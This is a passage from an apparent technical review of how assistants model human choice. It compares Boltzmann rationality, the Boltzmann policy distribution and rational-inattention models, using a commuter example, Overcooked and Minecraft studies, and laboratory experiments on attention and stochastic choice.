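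On every layout, the transformer predicted players better with α = 0.2 than with α = 1, so these players behaved more like people with firm habits than people with loose tendencies. A network that learned only from each player's actions during the game, without any prior model of good play, generally did worse than the BPD. Three minutes of play is too little to learn a person's whole policy, but it seems to be enough to work out how they depart from a sensible one.

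### Working with a partner

Better predictions should improve teamwork, and Laidlaw and Dragan tested this with robot players in the same three kitchens. They trained some robots with a Boltzmann-rational partner and others with partners drawn from the BPD. They then paired each robot with a simulated person, built by behaviour cloning on separate recordings, and ran 1,000 games of about a minute for each arrangement of starting positions.

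The robots trained with the BPD earned more than those trained with Boltzmann rationality on all three layouts. They approached the performance of robots trained against a behaviour-cloned partner but did not always beat them. Behaviour cloning needs far more human data.

Surprisingly, a robot that remembered its partner's past actions did hardly better than one that saw only the current state of the kitchen. Memory should let a robot adapt to its partner's habits, which is the whole advantage of the BPD over Boltzmann rationality. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with memory are hard to train. They had already had to abandon the direct approach and feed the robot the internal state of a network trained for prediction. Another possible reason is that the simulated partner was a single policy fitted to recordings of different people. If half of those people always go left and the other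 half always go right, behaviour cloning may produce a partner who goes either way at random, with no habit to adapt to.

In either case, teamwork seems to have improved mainly through practice with a variety of imperfect partners. The experiment doesn't show that a robot gains by learning one partner's habits.

A simulated partner is also an imperfect substitute for a person. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by behaviour-cloned models with the original recordings and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play, although Carroll and colleagues had found that results with such partners tracked results with real people. The best evidence that anticipating a partner helps with real people comes from *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which used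 a different method. People played Overcooked with three versions of an agent, and the version that predicted its partner's behaviour and acted accordingly had the highest average score on all five layouts. If it predicts that the person will deliver a finished soup, for example, it can start preparing onions for the next one.

### Habit or preference

The BPD requires a known reward, and the commuter example shows how much this matters. The assistant again starts at even odds on whether the commuter prefers A or B. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, four walks along A raise the odds that the commuter prefers A to 55 to 1. Under the BPD with α = 1, the same four walks raise them to only 1.8 to 1. No number of walks along A would raise them above 2.7 to 1, because the BPD treats the whole run as a single choice of policy.

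This caution is right only if the commuter is stuck in a habit and doesn't simply like A. Repetition alone can't show which is true, so an assistant would need evidence from other situations, such as what the commuter does on the way home. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest learning the reward in other environments first. They also expect the BPD to improve reward learning, because a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover an unknown reward. They left testing this to later work.

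*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives that expectation some theoretical support. It proves that the gap between the assumed human policy and the real one limits the error in the inferred reward. A model closer to actual behaviour therefore has a tighter limit on its error. This limit is for the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the BPD would do better on a typical person.

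### When people are far from optimal

Both the BPD and Boltzmann rationality also assume that the person is close to optimal most of the time. This was roughly true in small kitchens with a clear task. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem, in which an assistant that doesn't know the plan helps someone build a house in Minecraft. They compared eight models of the human builder but did not include the BPD.

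| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone (lower is better) | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for maximum reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models based only on reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Behaviour cloning predicted people well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, a method called piKL, searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what the cloned policy would do. So reward still helps describe people in this setting, but the starting point is recorded human behaviour instead of a neutral base distribution. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people.

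Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a cloned model with a memory of earlier actions predicted people better than one that saw only the current state. This is separate evidence for the central claim of the BPD. A model with memory can infer early on whether a builder is skilled or clumsy, much as the transformer in Overcooked could infer a player's habits. An assistant trained with piKL as its human model helped real participants finish houses with fewer actions than they needed alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

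Other researchers have combined near-optimal play with human data more directly. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, first train a network to play Overcooked well and then adjust it on recordings of people, so that the scarce human data go into learning how people fall short of optimal play. In tests with simulated users, the resulting human models carried over to unfamiliar kitchens, and robots trained with them usually collaborated better. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) keeps the population of partners indexed by a latent vector, but learns that population from simulated players and then tunes it on a small amount of human play. Both methods give up the BPD's main attraction, that it needs no human data in advance, for a starting point closer to real people.

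### Where habits come from, and how they change

Laidlaw and Dragan list consistent biases, muscle memory and limited computing resources among the possible reasons for people's consistency. The BPD doesn't distinguish between them. The assistant can use it to learn that the commuter keeps taking A, but not whether they would switch if the assistant put up a sign or gave them more time to think.

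Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, suppose that a person plans with a sensible procedure but stops early, and they estimate from behaviour how long each person keeps planning. In one example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue star when the path to the orange one is hard to find. Softmax cannot represent this, because the difficulty of finding the path changes neither the orange star's value nor its distance. An assistant that knew the agent's search was too short could help by giving a hint at the start.

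In a test on simulated agents that planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead, the model predicted 44% of moves in unfamiliar positions, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. It had a considerable advantage because the agents planned exactly as it assumes. On records of human chess games and of people describing colours to one another, Jacob and colleagues found that the model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and that its estimates of chess players' planning limits correlated with their skill. For chess players at least, a lasting limit on thinking seems a plausible cause of persistent mistakes.

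Habits also change, whereas the BPD assumes that a person keeps one policy throughout. This hardly matters in a three-minute game, but over months a commuter may try B one morning and never go back to A. After years of walks along A, the BPD's predictions would take a long time to shift to B. The model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* allows for steady improvement, but only as a separate assumption, because softmax does not describe how people learn. A realistic model would presumably need habits that last for a while and then sometimes change.

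The mixture of habit and softmax that Heitzig and Potham suggest requires the designer to specify the habit in advance. An assistant that used the BPD could learn the habit by watching the commuter, and could then consider which routes that particular person would ever take.

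## The third view: people economise on information

Watching the commuter can reveal a habit of taking A, but not how hard it would be to break that habit. Information-cost models measure this difficulty as the amount of information the person has to process to do something other than what they would do without thinking. On this view, a commuter who takes A may be making good use of limited attention, because finding out which route is best today would take more effort than it is worth.

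### Value minus the price of information

These models start from a default policy, which is what the person would do without processing any information about the present situation. The further someone's choice probabilities move from the default, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the more effort the models charge them. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, give the example of someone with savings to invest, who reads up on a few options and asks at the bank but can't go on searching forever, because the money earns nothing in the meantime. Such a person maximises

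expected value − (1/β) × divergence from the default.

The divergence uses natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Each nat subtracts 1/β points of value, so at β = 1 each bit subtracts 0.69 points.

To find the best probabilities, suppose the commuter shifts a little probability from A to B. For each unit shifted, expected value rises by the value of B minus the value of A, and the divergence changes by

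ln(probability of B ÷ default for B) − ln(probability of A ÷ default for A).

The shift is worthwhile as long as the gain in value exceeds 1/β times this change. At the best point the two are equal, which means that the odds of B over A are the default odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in value). The same holds for every pair of routes, so

probability of an action ∝ its default probability × exp(β × its value).

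If the default is uniform, it multiplies every option's weight by the same number and cancels out, leaving the ordinary softmax rule. At β = 1 the commuter takes A, B and C on 27%, 72% and 1% of mornings, as before. Moving from an even three-way split to these frequencies takes 0.65 bits of information. Always taking B would require another 0.93 bits, which would subtract 0.64 points and add only 0.32.

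Any other default changes the formula's predictions. Suppose that on autopilot the commuter takes A 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. At β = 1 they still take A on 74% of mornings, even though B is better and, by the model's standard, they are choosing as well as they can. Higher stakes weaken habits in this model, so if every route were worth three times as much, they would take A on only 28% of mornings.

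*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the logarithm in the cost from three assumptions about narrowing down possibilities. The cost depends only on how probable the remaining possibilities were, it is higher when they were less probable, and it adds up over successive steps. For example, picking one of eight equally likely routes must cost the same as halving the set three times. Only multiples of the logarithm of the probability have all these properties. A similar derivation led from Luce's rule to the exponential, but it concerned the odds instead of a cost.

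### Letting the default adapt

Economists have a theory of where the default comes from. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) proposed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. Matějka and McKay applied the idea to choices from a menu in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. The decision maker in their model knows how often each kind of situation occurs, but not which one they are facing. The decision maker can learn anything about it, but each bit of information lowers their utility by a fixed amount.

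The default in this version is the person's own average behaviour, so if the commuter takes A on a fifth of all mornings, A has a default probability of 20%. The average divergence of the person's behaviour in each situation from this default is the mutual information between situation and action. Any other default would make the average divergence larger, so a person who could choose their default would choose this one.

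Suppose roadworks and crowds reshuffle the routes' values every night, so that each morning one route is worth 5, another 4 and the third 1, with every order equally likely. Before looking, the commuter has no reason to favour any route, so their default is to choose each with probability one third. At β = 1, they take the best route on 72% of mornings. Matějka and McKay prove that the ordinary softmax rule holds whenever the options look alike beforehand in this way. Their proof doesn't need the Gumbel errors that the random-utility derivation assumes.

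But if B is worth 5 every morning and the commuter knows it, they have nothing to find out. The best default is then "always take B", which they can follow without processing any information, so the lapses disappear. The mutual-information version can therefore explain lapses only if the values vary or the default has not yet adjusted to the environment. The original commuter, for whom B is always a point better than A, might have formed their default before route B opened.

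An adaptive default also solves the problem of near-duplicates. Matějka and McKay show that if a person knows two options are equally good, even without knowing how good, they treat them as one. Listing the two pavements of route B separately only splits B's share between them, and A keeps its 27%. The LESS model gets this result by using a measure of similarity, while here it follows from what the person knows in advance.

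Psychologists Lai and Gershman have a version of the model, called policy compression, in which the same mutual information measures how much memory a policy takes up. A policy that prescribes a different action for every situation takes more memory than one that usually prescribes the same action. We would therefore expect people with little memory to spare to fall back on whatever they do most often.

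The default usually can't be written as a formula, but a computer can find it. The computer starts from a guess, applies the choice rule in every situation, averages the resulting choices to get a new default, and repeats. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) connects this procedure to methods from optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. It also extends the results to menus with infinitely many options, such as every path an arm could take.

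### Options that never repay attention

Ordinary softmax gives every option a positive probability, but with an adaptive default some options can have a probability of exactly zero. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that a rationally inattentive person considers only a subset of the menu, called the consideration set.

Whether an option belongs to the set depends on a single number, the average over all situations of

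exp(β × the option's value) ÷ the sum, over all options, of default × exp(β × value).

In each round, the computer multiplies the option's default probability by this number. The number settles at 1 for options in the consideration set. If it stays below 1 for an option, that option's default probability shrinks towards zero.

Suppose route A is always worth 4 and route B is always worth 5. Route C is usually worth 1, but a street market makes it worth 7 on one morning in twenty. If the commuter always takes B, the number for C at β = 1 is 0.95 × exp(−4) + 0.05 × exp(2), or 0.39. So the commuter never takes C, even though it is sometimes the best route. Knowing when the market is on would gain them 0.1 points a day on average, but checking costs more than that. At half the price per bit (β = 2), the number rises to 2.7 and C enters the consideration set. A never enters, because B is better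 every morning.

Matějka and McKay have a similar example with a train and two buses. The train is always worth 0.5, and each bus is equally likely to be fast, worth 1, or slow, worth 0. If the buses are rarely slow on the same day, the traveller ignores the train and only tries to find out which bus is faster, even though the train would be the best choice when both are slow. If each nat of information reduces the traveller's payoff by 0.4 points, their model implies that this happens as long as the chance of both buses being slow is below about 17%.

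An assistant that sees no walks along C therefore can't conclude that C is always a bad route, or that the commuter would ignore it if information were easier to get. Whether an option is in the consideration set also depends on what else is on the menu. Matějka and McKay describe someone who can take a sure half point or gamble on an option that gives one point in an unlikely state of the world and nothing otherwise. Finding out the state isn't worth the trouble, so this person always takes the sure half point. Then a third option becomes available, which gives a large number of points in the likely state and loses as many in the unlikely one. Now the state is worth investigating, and if it turns out to be the unlikely one, the person may take the gamble they used to ignore. Adding the third option has made the gamble more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows.

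The theory often predicts that a person will use only a few distinct actions, even when they could choose anything on a continuous scale. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in their review *Rational Inattention*, give the example of a shop that could charge any price but keeps alternating between a regular price and a sale price. Jung, Kim and colleagues, in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, point out that such actions persist when the problem repeats. Some of the regularity that the second view attributes to a stable policy could therefore come from economising on attention.

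### A price per bit or a limit on bits

So far, each bit of information has reduced the commuter's payoff by a fixed amount, and the commuter could process as many as they found worthwhile. The fixed-capacity version caps the number of bits, and the commuter gets the most value they can within that cap.

Choices from a single menu can't show whether a person faces a fixed penalty per bit or a cap on bits. If the routes are reshuffled every night, a commuter who loses 0.69 points per bit processes 0.65 bits each morning. A commuter with a cap of 0.65 bits and no penalty takes the three routes with the same probabilities. The standard way to maximise something under a limit is to subtract a penalty for each unit of the limited resource used, and to adjust that penalty until the limit is just met. This penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, equals the extra value per unit from loosening the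 limit slightly. The formula to maximise is then the same as under a fixed penalty, so the solution is too. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe β in such problems as a number chosen afterwards so that the constraint holds.

The versions predict different choices when the problem changes. If the stakes double, so that the routes are worth 10, 8 and 2, the commuter who gives up a fixed amount of value for each bit processes 1.05 bits and takes the best route on 88% of mornings. The commuter with the cap can't process any more than before and still takes it on 72%, so an observer would have to halve β to 0.5 to describe this commuter with a softmax rule. If the stakes stay at their original level but the worst route is closed each morning, the capped commuter can use all 0.65 bits to tell the other two apart, and β rises from 1 to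 about 2.7. So β is a property of the person alone if each bit takes away a fixed amount of value, but with a fixed capacity it also depends on the menu and the stakes.

Which version is more realistic probably depends on the decision. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), Sims treats capacity as a single pool that a person divides among everything they have to deal with, and all these uses together determine its shadow price. A short walk uses little of the pool and hardly affects the shadow price, so even someone with a firm overall limit may act on the walk as if the shadow price per bit were fixed. A cap on the individual decision seems more plausible when time is short, for instance at a crossing where the lights are about to change.

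Matějka and McKay note that their choice formula holds whether the price of information or the capacity to process it is fixed. If capacity is fixed, its shadow price replaces the price of information in the formula. They prefer to assume a fixed price because it lets people give a choice more attention when more is at stake.

### The same trade-off over whole policies

The formula does not require the options to be single actions. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, apply it to a person who chooses among policies, with a prior distribution in place of the default. The result is

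probability of a policy ∝ its prior probability × exp(β × its expected reward),

which is the BPD, with Laidlaw and Dragan's base measure as the prior. Their training objective, average reward minus a divergence from the base distribution, is the same trade-off with policies in place of actions.

The difference is how often the person processes information. If the only policies are the three pure habits, equally weighted, a commuter at β = 1 processes 0.65 bits once to choose a habit and then keeps it. A commuter who chooses afresh processes 0.65 bits every morning, or about 130 bits over 200 mornings.

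At the ordinary rate of 0.69 points per bit of information, this example doesn't support reading the BPD as a theory of efficient habits, in which people think once and then save themselves the trouble. A habit of taking A loses 200 points over 200 mornings, while making certain of B would take only 1.1 points. A person who could settle the matter once and for all at that rate would almost never end up with the A habit. But the BPD in this example uses the average worth of one walk as the reward, so β = 1 implies a rate 200 times as high, or about 139 points a bit. That could be right if changing a policy is much harder than making a single choice, or if the person doesn't realise how long the policy will last. Otherwise, a lasting habit that loses so many points looks more like an error than a saving, although the formula that describes it is the same.

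### Well-spent effort without planning

The models require only that people behave as if they had allocated their effort well, so a lapse can be called deliberate even though nobody calculates a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Maćkowiak and colleagues state the central assumption of rational inattention in these "as if" terms. Gottwald and Braun distinguish such readings from process models, in which the calculation represents something the person actually does while reasoning.

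The theory would even be self-defeating if it described a conscious process, because finding the best trade-off between value and effort is harder than finding the best route. A person too busy to find the route could hardly find the trade-off. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that people do not reason about their own limits, but search at random and stop when their resources run out. The probabilities describe what an observer sees.

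One such search, from Ortega and colleagues, gives exactly the right probabilities. A route comes to the commuter's mind with its default probability. They accept it with probability exp(β × (its value − 5)), where 5 is the highest value a route could have, and otherwise wait for another idea. With a uniform default and β = 1, they accept B whenever they think of it, A 37% of the time and C 2% of the time. They end up taking A on 27% of mornings, B on 72% and C on 1%, after an average of 2.2 ideas. They never compare two routes or work out how much effort thinking takes, but they need some sense of how good a route could be.

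The procedure also works for large menus. In a simulation with a million policies, Ortega and colleagues found that the number a searcher had to inspect grew roughly in proportion to β. This number did not depend on the size of the menu, as long as the share of good policies stayed the same. A perfectly rational searcher would have had to inspect all one million.

Evolution, practice or luck could produce a process like this, and the person may not know that the effort they save is worth the lapses. For an assistant, the important part of "deliberate" is that the lapses should respond to incentives. If information becomes easier to take in or the stakes rise, the commuter should make fewer of them.

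### Whether bits measure effort

The main objection to these models is that Shannon information may be a poor measure of mental effort. It measures how much uncertainty a person removes, regardless of how hard that was to do. Sims himself gives the example of a drug company's chief executive who might approve a clinical trial, commission a study of which package consumers prefer, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If yes and no are equally likely in each case, each answer yields one bit, though the three take very different amounts of money and effort to get. He therefore limits the theory to freely available information that people fail to use.

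The problem remains within that limit. Finding one name among 1,024 takes 10 bits. Someone with a sorted list can do it in about 10 steps by halving the list each time, while someone with an unsorted list has to check about 500 names on average. Shannon information also doesn't depend on how alike two situations are. Telling apart two equally likely situations takes one bit, whether they are a street with 50 people and one with 51, or an empty street and a packed one.

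People's choices also deviate from the model. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, by Caplin, Dean and Leahy, lists known violations, including asymmetries in learning, context effects and a weaker response to incentives than the model predicts. The paper describes the Shannon version as an ideal form of attention-constrained choice and proposes more general cost functions that allow for these patterns.

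Defenders of the Shannon cost reply that it is a baseline. Matějka and McKay point out that it is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions a person needs if they are free to choose the questions. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, assume only that a decision reduces uncertainty and that reducing it uses up resources. These assumptions allow a family of cost functions, many of which let a person save effort by splitting a decision into stages, such as choosing a side of the river and then a street. The Shannon cost is the same whether or not the decision is split, which Gottwald and Braun take as a sign that it may be the lowest cost any strategy can achieve. They suggest using it as a standard when nothing is known about the particular decision process.

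This reply is reasonable for a designer who knows nothing about how the commuter thinks, but the actual effort may be far above the lower bound. How much this matters depends on the conclusion. The exact softmax formula depends on the Shannon cost, as Maćkowiak and colleagues note. Two other predictions are more robust. Most models of costly information imply that people respond more accurately when the stakes rise, and small consideration sets require only that people are free to choose what to learn about.

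### Defaults learned from recordings

Some recent assistants use a human model of this form, with a default learned from recordings of people. In piKL, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in their Minecraft study, the default is a policy cloned from recorded play, and a divergence penalty keeps the planned actions close to it. The model would reduce to pure imitation at β = 0 and to pure planning at very high β. The divergence in such a model need not measure effort, because the default is learned from play that already includes any habits, slips and inattention the builders had.

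Heitzig and Potham suggest a mixture in which the person follows a habit with some probability and otherwise chooses by softmax. Suppose the commuter follows the habit on half of all mornings, and the habit is to take A 80% of the time. They will then take A on at least 40% of mornings, however much better B becomes. If the default multiplies the exponential instead, as in piKL, A's share falls towards zero as B's advantage grows. So even if both models fit the past walks equally well, they give a designer different predictions about whether a warning about A would change the commuter's route.

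## Can behaviour tell the views apart?

A warning about route A would be such a test, because two models that fit the same past walks make different predictions once something changes. Without a change, past choices don't answer most of the question, or even show how much the commuter cares which route they take.

### What one set of choices leaves open

Suppose the assistant has watched so many walks that it knows the frequencies exactly: 27% for A, 72% for B and 1% for C. Under the softmax rule, the natural logarithm of the odds of B over A equals β times the difference in their values. That logarithm is about 1 here, so β is about 1 if B is worth one point more than A, and about 0.1 if B is worth ten points more. A careful person with weak preferences among the routes would therefore produce the same frequencies as a careless person with strong ones.

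A default policy adds another unknown, because the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the log of the default odds plus β times the difference in value. The same frequencies fit a commuter who finds all three routes equally good and has a default of 27%, 72% and 1%. They also fit a commuter who values A one point more than B but whose default favours B over A by 7.4 to 1.

Experimenters get around the problem of scale by paying a known prize for correct answers, so they don't have to infer the size of the reward from the choices. The assistant at the gates has no such independent measure, but it can see the order of the walks as well as their frequencies. A long run of walks along A would count against the view that the person prefers B and makes independent errors, but a liking for A would explain the run as well as a habit would.

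### The equivalence theorem

The two most familiar explanations of softmax are random-utility models, which add a random error to each option's fixed score, and rational-inattention models, in which information takes effort to acquire. They are hard to separate because both can produce softmax, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) proves that the overlap extends far beyond it.

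The theorem of Fosgerau and colleagues allows almost any distribution of errors, including errors correlated across options, so that two similar routes seem good on the same days. The errors must have finite averages, vary continuously, be able to take any value, and not depend on the fixed scores. For each such distribution, they construct a "generalized entropy", a measure of information that replaces Shannon's. A person who gives up value in proportion to the information they take in, measured this way, chooses with exactly the same probabilities as the person with random errors. The reverse holds for every measure in this family, provided that the random-utility model gives a score of minus infinity to any option the inattentive person never considers.

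We can convert an information-cost model into a random-utility model by adding a constant to each option's value. With Shannon's measure and β = 1, the constant is the logarithm of the option's default probability. Suppose the routes' values vary from morning to morning, and the commuter takes A on 80% of all mornings and each of the other two on 10%. On a morning when the routes are worth 4, 5 and 1, an information-cost model gives the commuter a 74% chance of taking A and a 25% chance of taking B. A random-utility model with scores of 3.8, 2.7 and −1.3 gives the same chances. An assistant would want to know which route is better for the commuter, but the choices don't settle this, because B is better under the first model and A under the second.

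The published version of the theorem, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), states that the equivalence holds for one given set of prior beliefs about the options. This limit makes tests possible. If A is no longer usually the best route, the commuter's default will change, and so will the constants. Anyone who explains the choices by random utility then has to assume that the commuter's tastes have changed. The constants can also change with the menu. Some information costs lie outside the family the theorem covers, and the theorem concerns only the probabilities of a single choice, so it doesn't cover whether a lapse on Monday is repeated on Tuesday.

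A good fit to existing data is therefore weak evidence for either model, and choosing the wrong one can still matter. Zhu (2026), in *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, compared the two in an experiment calibrated to ModeCanada, a dataset on how Canadian travellers choose their transport. A softmax model in which travellers know everything fitted about as well as one in which they have to find out travel times. But it was less accurate about travellers' preferences over travel time and about how they would respond to a faster service. Zhu assumes the price of information is known, which removes the problem of scale. The comparison shows how an error about attention would affect a forecast, but it doesn't measure how inattentive real travellers are.

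### Predictions when something changes

The table gives each model's predictions for six changes. The percentages are for the commuter at β = 1. In the information-cost columns, the routes' values are reshuffled every night and the default has adapted to the environment.

| Change | Boltzmann rationality | BPD | Information cost, fixed price | Information cost, fixed capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
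| Same question again | A fresh, independent error | The same lapse tends to recur | Depends on whether the person keeps what they learned | Depends on whether the person keeps what they learned |
| Stakes double | Best route rises from 72% to 88% | New habits are better; an existing one may stay | Best route rises from 72% to 88% | Best route stays at 72% |
| Menu grows | Old options lose share in proportion | The same for newly formed pure habits | An old option can gain | An old option can gain |
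| Best option duplicated | Its share rises from 72% to 84% | The same for pure habits, unless the base measure merges copies | No change if the person knows they are copies | No change if the person knows they are copies |
| One option is more often best | No change on a day with the same values | Fewer lapses in common situations, more in rare ones | Lapses lean towards the usual winner; fewer bits | Lapses lean towards the usual winner; bits stay at the cap where they are useful |
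| Time is short | None, unless β falls | None, unless β falls | Choices move towards the default if bits become dearer | Choices move towards the default as the cap falls |

Two entries for the BPD need explaining. The BPD describes which policies people are likely to have for given rewards, but not how they revise a policy when the rewards change. It also scores a policy by its average reward, so a mistake in a rare situation lowers the score very little, and policies with such mistakes remain fairly probable.

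Raising the stakes can distinguish a fixed price of information from a fixed capacity, but not from Boltzmann rationality. The fixed-price and Boltzmann models both hold β constant, so both predict that people choose better when more depends on the choice. Finding this in an experiment doesn't by itself show that people were more attentive.

### Raising the stakes

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) describes a task in which the right answer is in plain view but tedious to find. A screen shows 100 red and blue balls. Participants know that either 49 or 51 are red, with equal probability, and choose between two actions, one that pays only if 49 are red and one that pays only if 51 are. There is no time limit, so anyone willing to count can be right every time.

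The 46 participants, students at New York University, did this 50 times for each of four prizes. They were right 62% of the time when the prize was $2 and 77% of the time when it was $30. If mistakes were equally common in both directions, their choices carried about 0.04 bits of information about the balls at the lowest prize and 0.22 bits at the highest. A fixed cap on the bits per decision would have made these two figures equal.

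Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, repeated the test with 52 people. They paid participants in percentage points of the chance to win $40, because a person may not value $30 fifteen times as much as $2. Accuracy rose from 67% with 5 points at stake to 75% with 95. Dean and Neligh also conclude that the results rule out a fixed capacity.

That conclusion applies to a cap on each decision when people can take as long as they like, but it doesn't rule out the single pool of attention that Sims describes. A participant who counts more carefully for a larger prize may have less attention left for the next screen or for planning their evening.

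Accuracy also rises far too little to fit a fixed price per bit. Someone who is right 62% of the time for $2 has a β of about 0.24 per dollar. With that β, they would be right 99.9% of the time for $30. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, the β that fits the average accuracy falls about twelvefold between the lowest and the highest stakes. Boltzmann rationality also keeps β constant, so it fails in the same way. The participants behaved as if each further bit were harder to get than the last, which puts them somewhere between the fixed-price and the fixed-capacity models.

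Averaging might explain part of this. If half the participants always count and the other half always guess, average accuracy hardly changes with the prize, whatever each person's β. Dean and Neligh therefore compared pairs of prizes for each person separately. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon model predicts in 66 of the 221 comparisons, and significantly faster in 8. Some participants were close to guessing at every prize, some were nearly always right even for 5 points, and others improved as the prize grew, so a single β fitted to the whole group would describe few of them.

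A looser theory fits better. It requires only that people make sensible use of what they have learned and that their accuracy doesn't fall as the prize rises. 81% of participants showed no significant violation of it, though Dean and Neligh admit that the test is undemanding.

*Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* similarly reports that choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later became less random as the amounts grew. The paper warns that its attention model assumes this effect, so the finding can't count as a test of the model.

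Another experiment by Caplin and Dean varied where attention was useful. The number of red balls was 29, 31, 69 or 71. In one version, telling 29 from 31 was worth $10 and telling 69 from 71 only $1, and in another the prizes were swapped. The 24 participants were right 73% of the time when $10 was at stake and 65% when $1 was. People seem to direct their effort as well as increase it. A person with a fixed capacity could do the same by moving bits from one distinction to the other, so this result isn't evidence against a fixed capacity.

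Dean and Neligh also tested whether difficulty matters when the stakes are equal. The number of red balls could be anywhere in a range around 50, such as 41 to 60, and 23 participants earned $10 for correctly judging which half of the range it was in. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball further from 50. Both the Shannon cost and ordinary softmax imply instead that mistakes are equally common throughout each half, because the payoffs are the same. For an assistant, this means that a frequent mistake can still have serious consequences. The commuter may often confuse two very different routes because the difference is hard to see.

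### Adding an option

The strongest evidence that people adjust their attention comes from an experiment in which adding an option made an existing one more popular. Matějka and McKay had described how this could happen, and Dean and Neligh tested it with 28 people. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Participants could take a sure 50 points or choose option b, which paid slightly less than 50 if there were 49 red balls and slightly more if there were 51 (40 and 55 points in one version). They had so little to gain from b that looking at the balls was hardly worth the effort.

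Dean and Neligh then added an option c, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. Now it was worth looking, and those who found 51 red balls had a reason to choose b. When there were 51, b's share of choices rose from 28% to 56%. Caplin and Dean found a smaller rise with similar payoffs, from 23% to 39%.

No random-utility model with fixed tastes and fixed information allows b's share to rise when c is added to the menu. Some people who would have chosen b may now choose c, but nobody switches to b from another option. Under Boltzmann rationality, b's share must fall. By the equivalence theorem, a random-utility model can still match the choices from each menu separately, but it needs different scores for b before and after c is added.

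The samples are small. Only seven people faced each version of the payoffs in Dean and Neligh's experiment, and the rise was not significant in one of the four versions. But the effect appeared in both experiments, and it is hard to explain unless people looked more carefully when c was available. This is good evidence that some lapses respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Even when c was available, participants failed to choose b 44% of the time when b was best. These lapses could be sensible savings of effort or plain mistakes, and the test can't show how many were of each kind.

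Duplicate options are less useful for distinguishing the views. In the study behind the LESS model, extra paths on one side of an obstacle drew fewer people than softmax predicts. This is evidence against softmax over a plain list of paths, but it doesn't show why people group similar options. The equivalence theorem implies that correlated errors explain such grouping as well as shared information does.

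Fosgerau and colleagues illustrate shared information with five options that are equally promising in advance. Three belong to one group and two to another, and a person who looks at one option also learns something about the others in its group. In their calculation, the person chooses each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each in the smaller group 17%. The person picks the best option 35% of the time, compared with 28% under the Shannon cost. A random-utility model whose errors are correlated within each group would give the same choices.

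An information cost doesn't automatically solve the problem of duplicates either, although *A Maximum Entropy Model of Bounded Rational Decision-Making* describes Ortega and Braun's version as a way to avoid Luce's axiom. If the assistant lists the two pavements of route B separately and gives each the same default weight as any other route, B's share grows just as it does under softmax. To prevent this, the default has to treat the pavements as one route. A better experiment would vary whether people know that two options are copies, because this knowledge is decisive only in the information-cost model.

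### Asking the same question again

Independent errors should make people change their answers when a question comes up again. A person who is saving effort has less reason to change, at least if they know the question is the same and remember their answer. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles, who chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, other questions separated the repetitions, and nobody told the students that questions would repeat. In another, they answered each question three times in a row and knew this in advance.

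When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so even when the same question came three times in a row. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had switched said they had done so on purpose, typically to spread their bets. Also, 29% of the students paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them.

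Almost all the switching was on questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had designed to be hard, where each lottery had some advantage over the other. In one hard question, students chose between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and a lottery with an even chance of 16 or 94. The second lottery was worth 7.25 tokens more on average, and 39% of the students varied their answer when the repetitions were far apart. On another question, one lottery was worth only half a token more on average but never paid less than the other, and just 6% varied their answer.

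Softmax over average winnings predicts the reverse. If everybody had the same β, low enough for 39% to vary their answers on the hard question, about 75% should have varied them on the question with the half-token gap. Allowing for each student's aversion to risk did not remove the pattern. In a separate experiment with ten times as much money at stake, Agranov and Ortoleva asked one of the questions three times in a row, and half the participants still changed their answer, about as many as before.

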